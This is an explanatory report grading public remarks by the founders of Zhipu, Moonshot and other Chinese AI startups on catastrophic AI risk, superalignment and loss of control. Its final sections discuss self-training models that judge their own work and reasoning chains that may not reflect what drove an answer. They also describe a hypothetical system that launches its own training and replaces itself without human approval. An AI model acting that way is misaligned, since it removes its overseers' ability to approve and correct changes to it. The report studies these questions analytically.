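# What the Founders of Five Chinese AGI Startups Said About the Risks of Advanced AI, 2023–2025

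## Who are the founders, and what counts as a remark on catastrophic risk?

Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Baichuan are Chinese startups that build large language models, the type of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. All five are associated with the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Scientists in China and elsewhere have warned that AI this capable, or more so, could escape human control and even cause human extinction. The founders gave interviews and speeches throughout the period from 2023 to 2025. How much they said about these dangers, and how they described them, is some evidence of whether the people trying to build AGI in China think it is dangerous.

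### The companies and their leaders

Chinese reporters used to group the five with a sixth company, 01.AI, as the "six little tigers" (六小虎) of large models. According to 节点财经's *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026), the six took different directions after the rival laboratory DeepSeek disrupted the market. As of June 2026, Zhipu installs models on the premises of governments and companies, MiniMax sells to consumers and abroad, Moonshot concentrates on the underlying models, and StepFun builds its models into phones and cars. Baichuan, which turned to medicine, and 01.AI no longer compete in general-purpose models.

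Zhipu is the oldest of the five and has used the most names. It began in 2019 with technology from Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026). It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 as Knowledge Atlas Technology and changed its English name to Z.ai in July. Press coverage in June, including Shen (2026), *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, already used Z.ai as the international name. The company's monthly share return, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), uses the name Z.AI Co., Ltd.

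Tsinghua also connects Zhipu with two of its competitors. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, is a computer science professor there and advised Yang Zhilin, then an undergraduate, who went on to earn a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and started Moonshot in April 2023, according to Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026). Wang Xiaochuan also studied computer science at Tsinghua, and spent his career at the search company Sogou before co-founding Baichuan that same month, according to VietTimes' *Vương Tiểu Xuyên*. The other two founders came from large companies. Jiang Daxin of StepFun had been a global vice-president at Microsoft, according to 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026), and Yan Junjie of MiniMax had been a vice-president at the computer-vision firm SenseTime.

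At the end of 2026, four of the five startups were still releasing or selling general models. MiniMax released M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on 4 December, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). Its shares rose as much as 48% that day, according to Caixin's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026). Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. The company called it the world's largest open-weight model, meaning the largest whose parameters anyone may download, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot AI to operate in Singapore, jobs post shows* (2026). The market standings in the table come from The Straits Times' *China’s next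 AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026) and, for StepFun, from The Standard's *Chinese AI firms halt IPO plans after Shanghai party chief's downfall* (2026).

| Company | Year of founding | Who speaks for it | Training and earlier career | Main model | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 2019 | Zhang Peng, chief executive; Tang Jie, chief scientist | Both Tsinghua computer science; Tang is a professor there | GLM-5.4 | Trades in Hong Kong; shares over 85% below their June peak |
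| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Yang Zhilin, chief executive | Tsinghua; doctorate at Carnegie Mellon; Google Brain and Meta | Kimi K3 | Private, valued at about US$50 billion; heading for a listing in early 2027 |
| MiniMax | Early 2022 | Yan Junjie, chief executive | Doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; SenseTime | M4 | Trades in Hong Kong; shares fell below the issue price in November |
| StepFun | 2023 | Jiang Daxin, chief executive | Doctorate; Microsoft | Step 3 series | Private; halted its listing plans after 24 November |
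| Baichuan | 2023 | Wang Xiaochuan, chief executive | Tsinghua; Sogou | Baichuan-M4 (unrelated to MiniMax's M4) | Builds medical AI |

### What the companies said they were building

The question of whether pursuing AGI made founders readier to talk about catastrophe assumes that they pursued it, and the evidence for that is uneven. It is firmest for Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI. On 21 February 2024, the Chinese publication Overseas Unicorn posted a long interview with him, which the newsletter ChinaTalk later translated as *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. The interviewers asked whether a model company should present itself as pursuing AGI or as making a hugely popular app. Yang replied that for Moonshot "they are both goals in themselves." He estimated that fully realising AGI would cost tens of billions of dollars, which a business that funded its own research would earn along the way. He also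 warned that a company that cared too little about its users might never reach AGI. He expected AGI to be a commodity like electricity in fifty years.

Zhipu's statement from 2025 is weaker. Zhang Fan, then its chief operating officer, told the BEYOND Expo technology fair that OpenAI had set out five levels of AGI, and TechNode (2025) reported that Zhipu "aligns with this roadmap". The levels, from lowest to highest, are chatbots, reasoners, agents that act for a user, innovators, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. On that definition, a company can claim to be partway to AGI. However, Zhang Fan is neither Zhang Peng nor Tang Jie, and the sentence about the roadmap is the reporter's. TechNode's direct quotation from him is about turning intelligence into "scalable production".

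The other three founders' commitment to AGI is harder to establish from press coverage of their products and finances. 智东西's account of StepFun gives Jiang's title and career but no goal of his. Caixin reported MiniMax's claim that M4 was the most intelligent model it had trained, but that claim concerns one product. VietTimes wrote that Baichuan set out in 2023 to build language models able to compete with the world's best, which is an ambition to match rivals. Baichuan narrowed that ambition two years later. Reporters often count these firms among the AGI startups, but that label is not evidence of a founder's own commitment. For Jiang, Yan and Wang, the evidence has to come from their own speeches and interviews, which need dates because an aim from 2023 may have lapsed by 2025.

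### The vocabulary

AGI has no agreed threshold. Some speakers mean a system that equals a typical person at most desk work, others mean one that equals an expert in every field, and Zhipu describes a series of levels with no single point at which AGI is reached. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is also ambiguous because 通用 means both "general" and "general-purpose". When Yang spoke of 通用的表示方式, ChinaTalk translated it as a "general-purpose representation", and he meant nothing grander. A company that promises 通用 AI may mean a versatile tool more than an artificial mind.

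Superintelligence, often called artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that exceeds people in most or all kinds of mental work. The difference from AGI matters to the argument about danger because people can, at least in principle, check the work of a system about as capable as they are, but may be unable to check the work of one far more capable.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers do much of it in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a mass of text. In one common method, people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. The resulting chatbot follows instructions, declines some requests and makes fewer things up. Chinese engineers call this 对齐 ("lining up"), and founders often use the word to mean only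 this kind of training. In his interview, for example, Yang distinguished pre-training data from the more expensive data used for alignment, and said of alignment that "it can be solved as long as the right data can be found". He was talking about the supply of training examples. Someone who worries about superintelligence would use the same word for the problem of giving a powerful system goals that people can live with.

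Superalignment is the alignment of systems more capable than the people who supervise them. OpenAI popularized the term in July 2023, when it announced a research team of that name. Superalignment is difficult because the comparison method just described works only while the person comparing can tell which answer is better. If a model writes a hundred thousand lines of software with a flaw that no reviewer can find, the reviewer approves it, training rewards it, and the model learns to produce work that looks right even when it is wrong. A founder who uses the term in this sense has accepted that ordinary post-training may stop working.

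Loss of control (失控) means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. This could happen because the system resists correction, or because people have handed over so many decisions that they cannot take them back. In everyday Chinese, 失控 can also describe a skidding car, so a remark that uses the word has to be judged by what it says is out of control. A chatbot that insults customers does not meet the definition, because its maker can still switch it off.

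The word most likely to mislead is anquan (安全), which covers both safety and security, and so both accidents and attacks. In an invented example, a founder tells an audience of bankers, "大模型落地，安全是第一位的" ("in putting large models to work, anquan comes first"). A translator who writes "AI safety comes first" makes him sound like the scientists who warn of extinction. But if his next sentence promises that customers' records will never leave the bank's own servers, he meant data security. Zhipu earned 74% of its 2025 revenue from on-premises deployment, according to News Anyway, and clients who keep a model on their own machines are often buying data security. Without its context, the word is not evidence of concern about catastrophe.

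### Grading a remark

Catastrophic risk means the risk of harm as severe as mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Most public talk about AI risk concerns lesser harms, so this report uses a five-grade scale to separate the two. The examples are invented.

| Grade | What the speaker does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mentions no risk | "Our next model will halve the cost of writing software." |
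| 1 | Mentions present harms or legal compliance | "We label generated pictures and register our algorithms, as the rules require." |
| 2 | Treats alignment as a matter of product quality | "With better alignment the model follows long instructions and invents fewer facts." |
| 3 | Names loss of control or a failure of oversight | "Once a system improves itself, the people in charge may be unable to correct it." |
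| 4 | Names mass death or extinction as possible | "A system like this could end the human race, and nobody can yet rule that out." |

A grade 4 remark always counts as a remark on catastrophic risk. A grade 3 remark counts only if the loss of control it describes is general and lasting, so a remark about a single robot running loose in a warehouse does not count. Grades apply to individual remarks, not founders, because a founder may mention extinction once and regulations fifty times. A sentence that fits two grades gets the lower one.

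Two kinds of remark need care. The first is a denial, such as a founder saying that AI will never wipe out humanity. This is not a grade 4 remark, because the founder hasn't granted that extinction is possible, but it belongs on the record as a denial because it shows willingness to discuss the subject. The second describes something that safety researchers fear and presents it as good news. Yang told Overseas Unicorn that models at the level of GPT-6 and beyond should "evolve on their own, breaking through the limits of human capability". Researchers who worry about loss of control would see a warning in that sentence, but Yang offered it as a reason why an AGI company can manage with a small staff. It is a grade 0 remark, because the grade reflects only the danger a speaker names.

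### Weighing the evidence

A full transcript is better evidence than a press summary because it shows the question, the whole answer and the qualifications. Yang's 2024 interview is available as a full transcript in translation, and ChinaTalk linked the Chinese original, so readers can check a disputed word. TechNode's report of Zhang Fan's talk is a summary. A summary can establish that a topic came up, but it is weak support for a grade that depends on one word, and it cannot show that the speaker left something out.

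Dates can also be unreliable. Tech Buzz China quotes Yang comparing AGI to the dark side of the moon, which stays mysterious while people see only the lit side, and dates the interview 7 August 2025. In another passage under the same title and date, Yang says that applications like GPT had emerged "since last year" and reached people outside the technical world. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so he was probably speaking in 2023, and August 2025 is probably when the interview was reposted. The quotation is still good evidence of his aim, but poor evidence that he held it in 2025.

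A company's signature on a voluntary AI safety pledge reveals less about what its founder thinks than an interview answer would, though it can bind the company more. Others may have drafted the pledge, and the person who approved it may not be the founder. A statement that the founder signs himself is stronger evidence of his views, though he has still only agreed to the wording.

A founder's silence on risk counts only if someone asked about it or the occasion invited an answer. Saying nothing about extinction while launching a coding tool doesn't show what a founder thinks about it. Yang's interviewers asked whether he had considered the "ultimate impact on human society" of the pursuit of AGI. He spoke of higher productivity, changing values, and people who work less for money and spend more of their lives in digital spaces, and he named no danger. That omission counts, but only a little,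 because the interviewers didn't mention risk to humanity and asked this at the end of a question about whether AGI was a trillion-dollar gamble.

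## What did Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Zhipu say?

Zhipu looks like the startup whose leaders have engaged most with the dangers of advanced AI. It was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments on frontier AI safety at the summit in May 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington. Zhang Peng, its chief executive, also personally signed a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists discuss extreme risks. But both are agreed texts, which are separate evidence from what Zhang and the chief scientist, Tang Jie, said in their own words.

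The table lists eight items in date order. It leaves out a panel at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. Each item is graded on the 0-to-4 scale by its most serious remark.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Audience | Key words | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 or later | Tang, lecture slides in Chinese | Not stated | "Intent alignment"; AGI and elementary consciousness within ten years | 2 |
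| 9 May 2024 | Tang, invited talk at the ICLR conference, Vienna | Machine-learning researchers | "SuperIntelligence and SuperAlignment" | 2 |
| May 2024 | Zhang, written statement on the Seoul commitments | Governments and press | Opens with the "promise" of AGI | Not graded |
| Second half of 2024 | Tang, lecture slides in Chinese | Not stated | Superalignment, to solve the safety problem of superintelligence | 3 |
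| 30 September 2025 | Zhang, launch of GLM-4.6, Beijing | Press | By 2030 AI may surpass people "in one or several aspects" | 0 |
| 10 January 2026 | Tang, AGI-Next summit, Beijing | Researchers and companies | "So-called 'superintelligence'"; machine consciousness | 0 |
| Undated, probably 2026 | Zhang, interview for the investor site Xueqiu | Investors | AI "may not be an absolute crisis" | 1, with a hedged denial |
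| 11 July 2026 | Tang, internal letter | Zhipu staff | Constraints that scale with the model's capabilities | 2 |

That is a fair amount of material, but little of it concerns danger. Neither man mentions mass death or extinction as a possibility in it, and the only grade 3 remark is a line on a lecture slide. The published interviews and reports contain no record of anyone asking either man whether AI could escape human control.

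### Tang's lectures in 2023 and 2024

Tang's position is easiest to follow in his slides, because he reused the same diagrams and changed the labels. The earliest slides are from his 2023 lecture *大模型时代的认知智能* ("Cognitive intelligence in the age of large models"), which include a screenshot dated 1 August 2023. In the lecture he set out a ten-year plan. In the first year his team would "align with OpenAI" (对齐OpenAI), which meant matching ChatGPT's functions with technology that China owned outright. By the third year its models would use tools and produce content that was trustworthy, reliable, safe and explainable. By the fifth they would reflect on their own decisions and work alongside people. In the tenth year they would reach AGI, which in Tang's description included machines that express emotion, discover scientific laws and have elementary consciousness (初级意识).

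Tang used the word anquan three times on that slide, for national security as a field of application, for the content models generate, and for the computing base the country needs. He didn't apply it to the conscious machine of the tenth year, where a researcher worried about loss of control would have used it.

The same lecture shows what Tang ordinarily meant by alignment. He described how his team turned a raw model into the chatbot ChatGLM, in five steps:

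1. They trained GLM-130B, a model with 130 billion parameters, on about a terabyte of data.
2. They added training on computer code to strengthen its logic.
3. They fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. Tang labelled this step 意图对齐, "intent alignment", and explained it as generating correct content.
4. They taught it to use tools such as a search engine.
5. They applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technical name for training on people's comparisons of answers.

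Elsewhere in the lecture he compared the main stages of such training to reading books, getting an education and fitting into society. When he showed the five-step chart in English the following year, he replaced "intent alignment" with "Instruction following". This is good evidence that alignment here meant getting a chatbot to do what its user asks, which is grade 2. Zhipu's technical report, *ChatGLM* (2024), uses the word in much the same way, listing "safety alignment" as one of several post-training steps.

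On 9 May 2024, Tang gave an invited talk, *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. According to ICLR's abstract, the talk would discuss the "opportunities, challenges, and risks of AGI". Near the end of his slides, Tang (2024) listed "Super Alignment" and "AI Security" among the next research directions. The others were a model trained on several kinds of data from the start and an operating system built around a language model. The same slide included the words "SuperIntelligence and SuperAlignment".

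The text on the slides doesn't explain the term or describe a risk. The phrase "loss of control" appears in a sample answer from Zhipu's image-reading model, which was explaining a joke about students' handwriting in exams. Tang may have said more aloud, since the slides also lack the history of AI from China's point of view that the abstract promised. Without an explanation, "Super Alignment" could mean anything from better post-training to controlling AI smarter than its developers, so it gets the lower grade, 2.

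The second Chinese lecture is more explicit. It dates from the second half of 2024, since it covers a video model that Zhipu finished in July. In *GLM*, Tang redrew the diagram from Vienna and spelled out the label, writing that researchers should study superalignment to "solve the safety problem of superintelligence" (解决超级智能的安全问题). Below the diagram, he asked how to achieve superalignment that accords with human values.

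This slide is the strongest evidence that Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, accepted the basic argument about superintelligence. Anquan could mean security against hackers here, but the question about human values makes that unlikely, because keeping intruders out of a system has nothing to do with whether its goals suit people. Tang wasn't describing product quality either, since nobody sold superintelligence as a product. The remark therefore gets grade 3, but it does not count as a remark on catastrophic risk because he named the problem without describing what would happen if nobody solved it.

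Tang gave superalignment one of the lecture's 59 slides and video generation more than 20. He also used 对齐 for matching text to video inside a model and for "Chinese alignment", one of the categories in which he said GLM-4 performed about as well as GPT-4 Turbo.

In 2019 he had predicted that AI would soon surpass people on any mental problem that a computational model could describe. Near the end of the 2023 talk, he predicted that AI would soon teach itself, overtake people in every respect and become superintelligent, perhaps investigating the laws of science and the origin of the world. He defined "soon" in both cases as 5 to 20 years, so the later forecast puts superintelligence between 2028 and 2043. If the early end of that range is right, the safety problem he had named a few slides earlier was urgent. He did not connect the forecast to that problem, or suggest that the safety research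 would have to finish first.

### A model that teaches itself

Tang's slides contain no method for superalignment. The nearest thing is a plan for making models more capable, which he called GLM-zero and presented in Vienna two slides after the one on superalignment. It is relevant here because it would reduce people's role in training.

The diagram borrows a distinction from psychology between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The language model and its stores of knowledge supply the fast kind. A separate component makes decisions, acts in the real world and receives feedback. In the background, the model writes its own exercises (self-instruct), reviews its own work (self-reflection) and criticises it (self-critics), a process Tang called "unconscious" learning. In the usual version of this technique, developers then train the model on the answers that survive the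 criticism and repeat the cycle. Tang's slides give only the labels, with no results. The name seems to echo AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go by playing against itself.

Zhang Fan, then Zhipu's chief operating officer, gave the reason for such a system in a December 2024 conference talk that QbitAI (2024) edited and published. He said that machines improve because people label data for them, and asked how people should label data once a machine reaches human-level ability, and where the machine would get more knowledge. He placed self-learning fourth on Zhipu's list of five levels on the way to AGI, and AI that surpasses humans fifth. He named GLM-zero as work towards the fourth level. He also said that there had been initial progress on superintelligence and superalignment, but gave no examples.

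Superalignment researchers start from the same observation. Zhang Fan treated it as a shortage of training data, which a self-teaching model would overcome. People worried about control are more concerned that a model that grades its own work can approve its own mistakes or develop aims its makers never chose, and that nobody would be well placed to notice.

Whether self-teaching is dangerous depends a good deal on who or what judges the answers. In Go, the rules determine who won. In programming, a test can show whether the code runs, and Tang later said that Zhipu had collected many programming environments for this kind of training. There is no such test for whether a system's behaviour accords with human values, the standard Tang had set for superalignment. His question about superalignment could therefore remain unanswered even if GLM-zero succeeded completely.

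### Zhang Peng on timing, jobs and crisis

Zhang's own remarks are mostly about what AI will be able to do and when. His statement in the UK government's press release on the Seoul commitments begins with the "promise" that AGI holds for transforming life. That opening line is too little to judge his view of the risks by, particularly since the occasion was a pledge about severe risks.

Zhang's best-known remark on superintelligence came on 30 September 2025, when Zhipu released its model GLM-4.6 in Beijing. The week before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had predicted that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. Zhang replied that the concept was too vague to tie to a date, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. "People reach different conclusions when discussing this issue," he said. He thought reaching or exceeding human intelligence by 2030 might mean surpassing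 people "in one or several aspects", while AI would probably still fall far short in many others.

Free Malaysia Today's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* (2025), another version of the Reuters report, summarizes Zhang's view more accurately in its headline. According to Reuters' opening sentence, superintelligence might arrive by 2030 but would surpass humans only in some respects. A system that beats people at a few things and trails them at many is not superintelligent by the usual definition. Zhang was in effect predicting that superintelligence would not arrive by 2030, a more cautious forecast than Altman's or the early end of Tang's.

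Zhang talked about timing but not danger, so the remark is grade 0. Reuters did not report anyone asking him about danger. The rest of its account covers overseas revenue, a coding subscription and Zhang's reaction to OpenAI singling out Zhipu as a fast-rising rival. He said the company was "flattered". A short news report from a product launch is weak evidence of what he thinks about risk.

Zhang did not argue that a long timeline is a reason not to worry yet, though his listeners may have taken it that way. That conclusion wouldn't follow from what he said, because an AI system that surpassed people at breaking into computers could do serious damage even if it were poor at most other things.

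The Xueqiu interview is much better evidence because it is long and the interviewer, Fang Sanwen, asked about the relationship between people and AI. Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* provides the conversation in English but doesn't date it. Zhang mentions an international event "last year" that sent users of a foreign social platform to a Chinese one. This fits American TikTok users' move to Xiaohongshu in January 2025, so the interview probably took place in 2026.

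Zhang Peng said AGI had been Zhipu's goal from its first day and was probably achievable as long as people defined it sensibly. One definition he offered was AI that reaches the average human level across a range of abilities. He also described five levels that Zhipu had once used: learning and compressing knowledge, reasoning, self-learning, rudimentary consciousness and full consciousness. He put current models around the middle of the third. Zhang Fan had given a different list, in which the top level was AI that surpasses humans.

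Several of Zhang's answers came close to the subject of control. He explained that older AI systems were white boxes whose workings engineers could follow, while modern ones are black boxes. A developer can copy such a model but "cannot fully decompose it and say exactly why it works". This is one of the main reasons researchers give for doubting they could detect a dangerous aim inside a model. Zhang presented it as a worthwhile trade-off because the results were surprisingly good.

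Fang also asked whether anyone had gone beyond the nine objections to machine intelligence that Alan Turing discussed in 1950, and Zhang said basically no one had. One of the nine is that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful to contemplate. Turing did not take this argument seriously, and Zhang did not mention it.

Zhang came closest to discussing the fate of humanity when Fang asked him about work, saying many people believed they were more likely to lose their jobs as AI became more capable. Zhang agreed that AI posed "a real challenge". He said it could now talk to people almost as an equal and might know more than the average person. People had never had to coexist with anything like it, and did not yet know how to do so harmoniously. But in earlier upheavals people had also feared that humanity faced a huge crisis or would be replaced, and they had adapted. He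 concluded that AI "may not be an absolute crisis" and might even speed up human evolution.

This is grade 1 because the harm under discussion was job loss. It is also a mild denial of a larger risk, since Zhang widened the subject to a crisis for humanity and then played it down. The word "may" leaves room for doubt.

Zhang's argument from history is reasonable up to a point. Predictions that machines would make people redundant have mostly been wrong, and societies have adjusted to very large changes. But he began by explaining why this technology is different. If people have never dealt with anything that converses as an equal and may know more than they do, their success with steam engines and computers is limited evidence about how they will cope with AI. It is even weaker evidence about how they would cope with losing control of AI, because adapting takes time and depends on people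 still being able to change course. Zhang did not discuss loss of control, and Fang did not ask him about it.

Later in the interview Zhang said that people extrapolate from the past in straight lines and cannot predict what lies outside their experience. He drew the business lesson that Zhipu should keep to its AGI ideal, take whatever form the market needed and not limit itself artificially.

### Tang in 2026

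On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. Tang convened it and gave one of the keynote talks. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half of a long Chinese transcript. Tang did not mention risk in that half, though he may have done so in the rest.

Tang did talk about superintelligence, but in less ambitious terms than in 2024. He said computers can store more than people, write logic "more complex than what humans can handle" and search faster. Together these abilities might produce "so-called 'superintelligence'", which would perhaps exceed people in certain areas. This was closer to what Zhang had said in September than to Tang's earlier forecast that AI would surpass humans in every respect. The remark about logic also describes a reason human supervision might fail, but Tang offered it as a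 strength of computers, so it is grade 0.

Tang also described self-awareness as a stage in making machines think like people. He wanted machines to be able to explain why they had produced something, what they were and what their goals were. He said he was "somewhat supportive" of the idea that AI might one day be conscious, though some of his colleagues disagreed. A machine that truthfully reported its goals would greatly help anyone trying to keep it under control, but Tang did not mention that use.

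In the same talk he also spoke frankly about falling behind, warning that China's open models might give a flattering impression and that the gap with the United States "might still be widening". The panel that followed had four topics: how companies were diverging, the next technical paradigm, strategy for AI agents, and whether a Chinese company could lead the world. In the discussion of the next paradigm, the speakers treated AI that improves itself as the next advance. Safety researchers regard such AI as a likely route to loss of control, but the moderator did not ask about its dangers.

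Two other speakers did bring up fear. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI argued that it should not stop progress. Zhang Bo, a senior Tsinghua computer scientist who gave the closing talk, said that people want AI to take on harder tasks but also fear that it will surpass them and become a new kind of subject, meaning an agent in its own right. He distinguished machines that act, machines that bear responsibility and machines that are conscious, and said people feared conscious machines most. Full consciousness is also the highest level on the scale that Zhang Peng described to Xueqiu.

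Zhang Bo then told his audience that people who run companies "may not need to think that far ahead". He said they did have to consider alignment and governance, but he doubted that machines should simply copy human beings, who are greedy and deceptive as well as virtuous. He thought the most important task was to govern the people who build and use AI. Zhipu had co-hosted the event and Tang, its chief scientist, had convened it, yet Zhang Bo could discuss the fear of conscious machines on stage. A ban on the topic therefore can't explain Tang's silence, although an elderly academician has more freedom to speak than the chief scientist of a company that had just listed its shares.

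Six months later, on 11 July 2026, Tang wrote to Zhipu's staff that the company would put AGI ahead of short-term commercial returns. He called this the "Touch High Plan", The Standard reported, and told them: "Anything short of the summit is failure." He listed four lines of research:

- AI that can carry out long and complex engineering projects.
- Agents that work as "digital employees", debating with one another, reviewing code and allocating resources.
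- Models that train themselves, creating new knowledge through AI-to-AI self-play.
- "Ultimate security governance", meaning constraints that grow stronger as the models become more capable.

In The Standard's account, the fourth item is the letter's only mention of risk. "Security" probably translates *anquan*, so Tang may have meant safety as well. The idea that constraints must scale with capability is serious because it implies that a fixed set of rules would eventually be too weak. But he didn't say how the constraints might fail or what harm would follow, and the item reads as one of four engineering goals. It is grade 2.

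The list clearly follows from the Vienna diagram, with self-training in place of GLM-zero and security governance roughly in place of superalignment. It carries more risk than the diagram did, because agents that allocate resources and models that learn from one another would leave people with less to check directly. Safety would then depend on the fourth line of research keeping pace with the other three. In its account of the letter, The Standard does not report how Zhipu would measure that, or whether it would delay a model if the constraints fell behind.

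## What did Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI say?

In February 2024, Tencent News journalist Zhang Xiaojun asked Yang Zhilin, the founder and chief executive of Moonshot AI, about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings on AI safety, about protecting humanity, and about what Yang would least like to see come of AGI. Yang answered each question in two sentences and named no danger.

Most of the evidence about Yang comes from three occasions in 2024. Full transcripts of his interviews with Overseas Unicorn and Zhang appeared on 21 February and 29 February respectively. In November he took questions from reporters at the launch of k0-math, a model that works through mathematical problems step by step, and the technology outlet Aifaner published part of the exchange. The later remarks are shorter.

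| Date | Occasion | Subject | What Yang said | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2024 | Overseas Unicorn | Interpretability | A model that is always right needs no explanation | 2 |
| 21 February 2024 | Overseas Unicorn | Shortage of data | The next AI should turn electricity alone into intelligence | 0 |
| 29 February 2024 | Tencent News | Hinton's warnings | They show confidence in the technology | 0 |
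| 29 February 2024 | Tencent News | Protecting humanity | Too early to consider; willing to add safety measures | 1 |
| 29 February 2024 | Tencent News | The outcome he would least like | He is optimistic | 0 |
| November 2024 | k0-math launch | A rival chatbot | AGI is a good outcome whoever achieves it | 0 |
| Probably 2025 | Interview | The future of AI research | He hopes the mountain has no end | 0 |
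| 10 January 2026 | AGI-Next summit, Beijing | Fear of AI | Fear should not stop progress | Not graded |

### Interpretability and trust

Overseas Unicorn's interviewers asked Yang, who had just called AI a black box, for his view on the American company Anthropic's repeated emphasis on interpretability, the effort to understand why a model does what it does. He replied that interpretability was at its core a matter of trust. If a model almost never hallucinated, or made things up, people wouldn't need an explanation "because what it says is all correct". He added that explanation might be just one part of alignment, and that a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, could count as an explanation.

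Anthropic's researchers use the word differently. They examine the numbers a network computes between question and answer, and try to work out which patterns represent which ideas. One purpose is to learn whether a model's answer depends on factors missing from its written reasoning. A chain of thought can't settle this, because it is more output from the same model. It may be accurate, but training that rewards convincing reasons can produce ones that had little influence on the answer.

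Yang's position is sensible for chatbots. Few people want to know how a calculator works, and someone who asks an assistant to summarize a contract mainly wants the summary to be right. The argument weakens once a system acts without supervision. A record of correct answers is evidence about the questions people have checked, but much weaker evidence about what the system would do with control of a company's servers, just as an accountant's perfect books do not prove that he would never steal. Yang was discussing chatbots, so the remark is grade 2.

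Yang expected people to give AI systems a great deal of access. With a long enough context (the amount of text a model can take in at once), a user could give a model everything on a hard disk, and it would become a "true new computer" that acted on what it had read. He thought a product's long-term value would depend on how much personal information its users were willing to enter. That required trust, and he wanted the user and the AI to become friends, so that the user could tell it anything. The one limit he mentioned was that assigning everyone a lifelong AI partner would be somewhat against human nature. He did not discuss what might happen if the AI was mistaken or someone else controlled it.

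### Alignment and the scaling law

In the same answer, Yang told the interviewers that alignment "also has scaling law", and that AI was fundamentally a pile of such laws.

A scaling law describes how a model's error changes with its number of parameters or the amount of data or computing power used to train it. Researchers usually write it as a power law, roughly L = a × N^(−b), where L is the loss, a measure of the model's error, N is one of those quantities, and a and b are constants estimated from experiments. The exponent b tends to be small. If it were 0.1, halving the loss would require multiplying N by 2^10, or about 1,000. Progress is expensive but predictable, so companies will commit large sums to a training run before seeing the result.

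Yang said that scaling could solve hallucination, though not necessarily in pre-training, because alignment had its own scaling law. If alignment follows such a law, the mistakes that remain after post-training should decrease steadily as developers add examples. He added that with the right data, "it can definitely be solved." The Chinese pronoun (它) most naturally refers to hallucination, so this is a narrower claim than a promise that alignment itself is solvable. The claim is grade 2.

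It is also plausible for mistakes that people can recognize. But more examples of the same kind would not help with flaws that reviewers cannot see, which are the difficulty behind superalignment. The claim then depends on having "the right data", and it is unclear who would supply that for work no person can judge.

Yang came close to discussing this difficulty in November 2024. Asked why Moonshot had been slow to release image and video features, he said that reasoning mattered more. He suggested judging a task by whether labelling it takes someone with a doctorate or anyone could do it, and said that the kind of labeller who is harder to find determines the upper limit of AI. He then said that people could not possibly label every step of reasoning for every question. Developers would use AI to multiply the human effort, so they might label 100 pieces of data and get a very large effect,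 "because the rest is AI thinking by itself."

Yang, like Zhang Fan of Zhipu a month later, treated the shortage of human labellers as a supply problem that AI could solve. That was why he thought progress had a very high ceiling.

### AI that runs on electricity

Yang's remarks about AI that improves itself are the most likely to alarm a safety researcher. In the Overseas Unicorn interview, he described current AI as a box with two cables, one for power and one for data, that produces intelligence when both are plugged in. Because the supply of data is limited, he wanted the next generation to work without the data cable and keep producing intelligence as long as it had electricity.

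He said developers might have a model generate its own training material, then train it on the results. He thought that by 2026 a company might use ten times as much computing to generate the material as to train on it. He called this "inference is training", where inference means running a finished model. He expected it to cut the cost of alignment data by several orders of magnitude. He also expected it to ease the energy shortage, because a company can spread inference over many sites, while a large training run needs one huge cluster.

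A week later he told Zhang that the next two milestones were a single design that could handle text, images and every other kind of input, and AI that could keep improving without human data. He did not list keeping such AI under control as a milestone. He expected both within two to three years, possibly sooner, and said that most other problems, including reasoning and agents, followed from them.

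The next month, scientists at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing agreed that AI must not be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve the step and help to carry it out. Yang's plan sounds like the thing they wanted to forbid, but generating one's own training data is different from improving oneself without permission. A mathematical model shows the difference:

1. Engineers give the current model a large set of problems, and it writes several solutions to each.
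2. A program discards every solution whose final answer is wrong.
3. The engineers train a new version on the solutions that remain.
4. They test the new version and decide whether to use it.

Although the model has written all of its own training examples, people started the process, chose the check and accepted the result, so the cycle does not cross the IDAIS line. If the system instead picked the problems, launched the training run on computers it could reach, and replaced itself with the new version, it would cross the line even if the data were identical, because nobody approved the change.

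Yang mostly described the first arrangement. His remark about unplugging the data cable concerns where the examples come from and leaves open who authorizes the training. He went further when he said that models at the level of GPT-6 and beyond could evolve entirely by themselves, but he did not say that they should do so without permission, so he was not proposing what IDAIS opposed.

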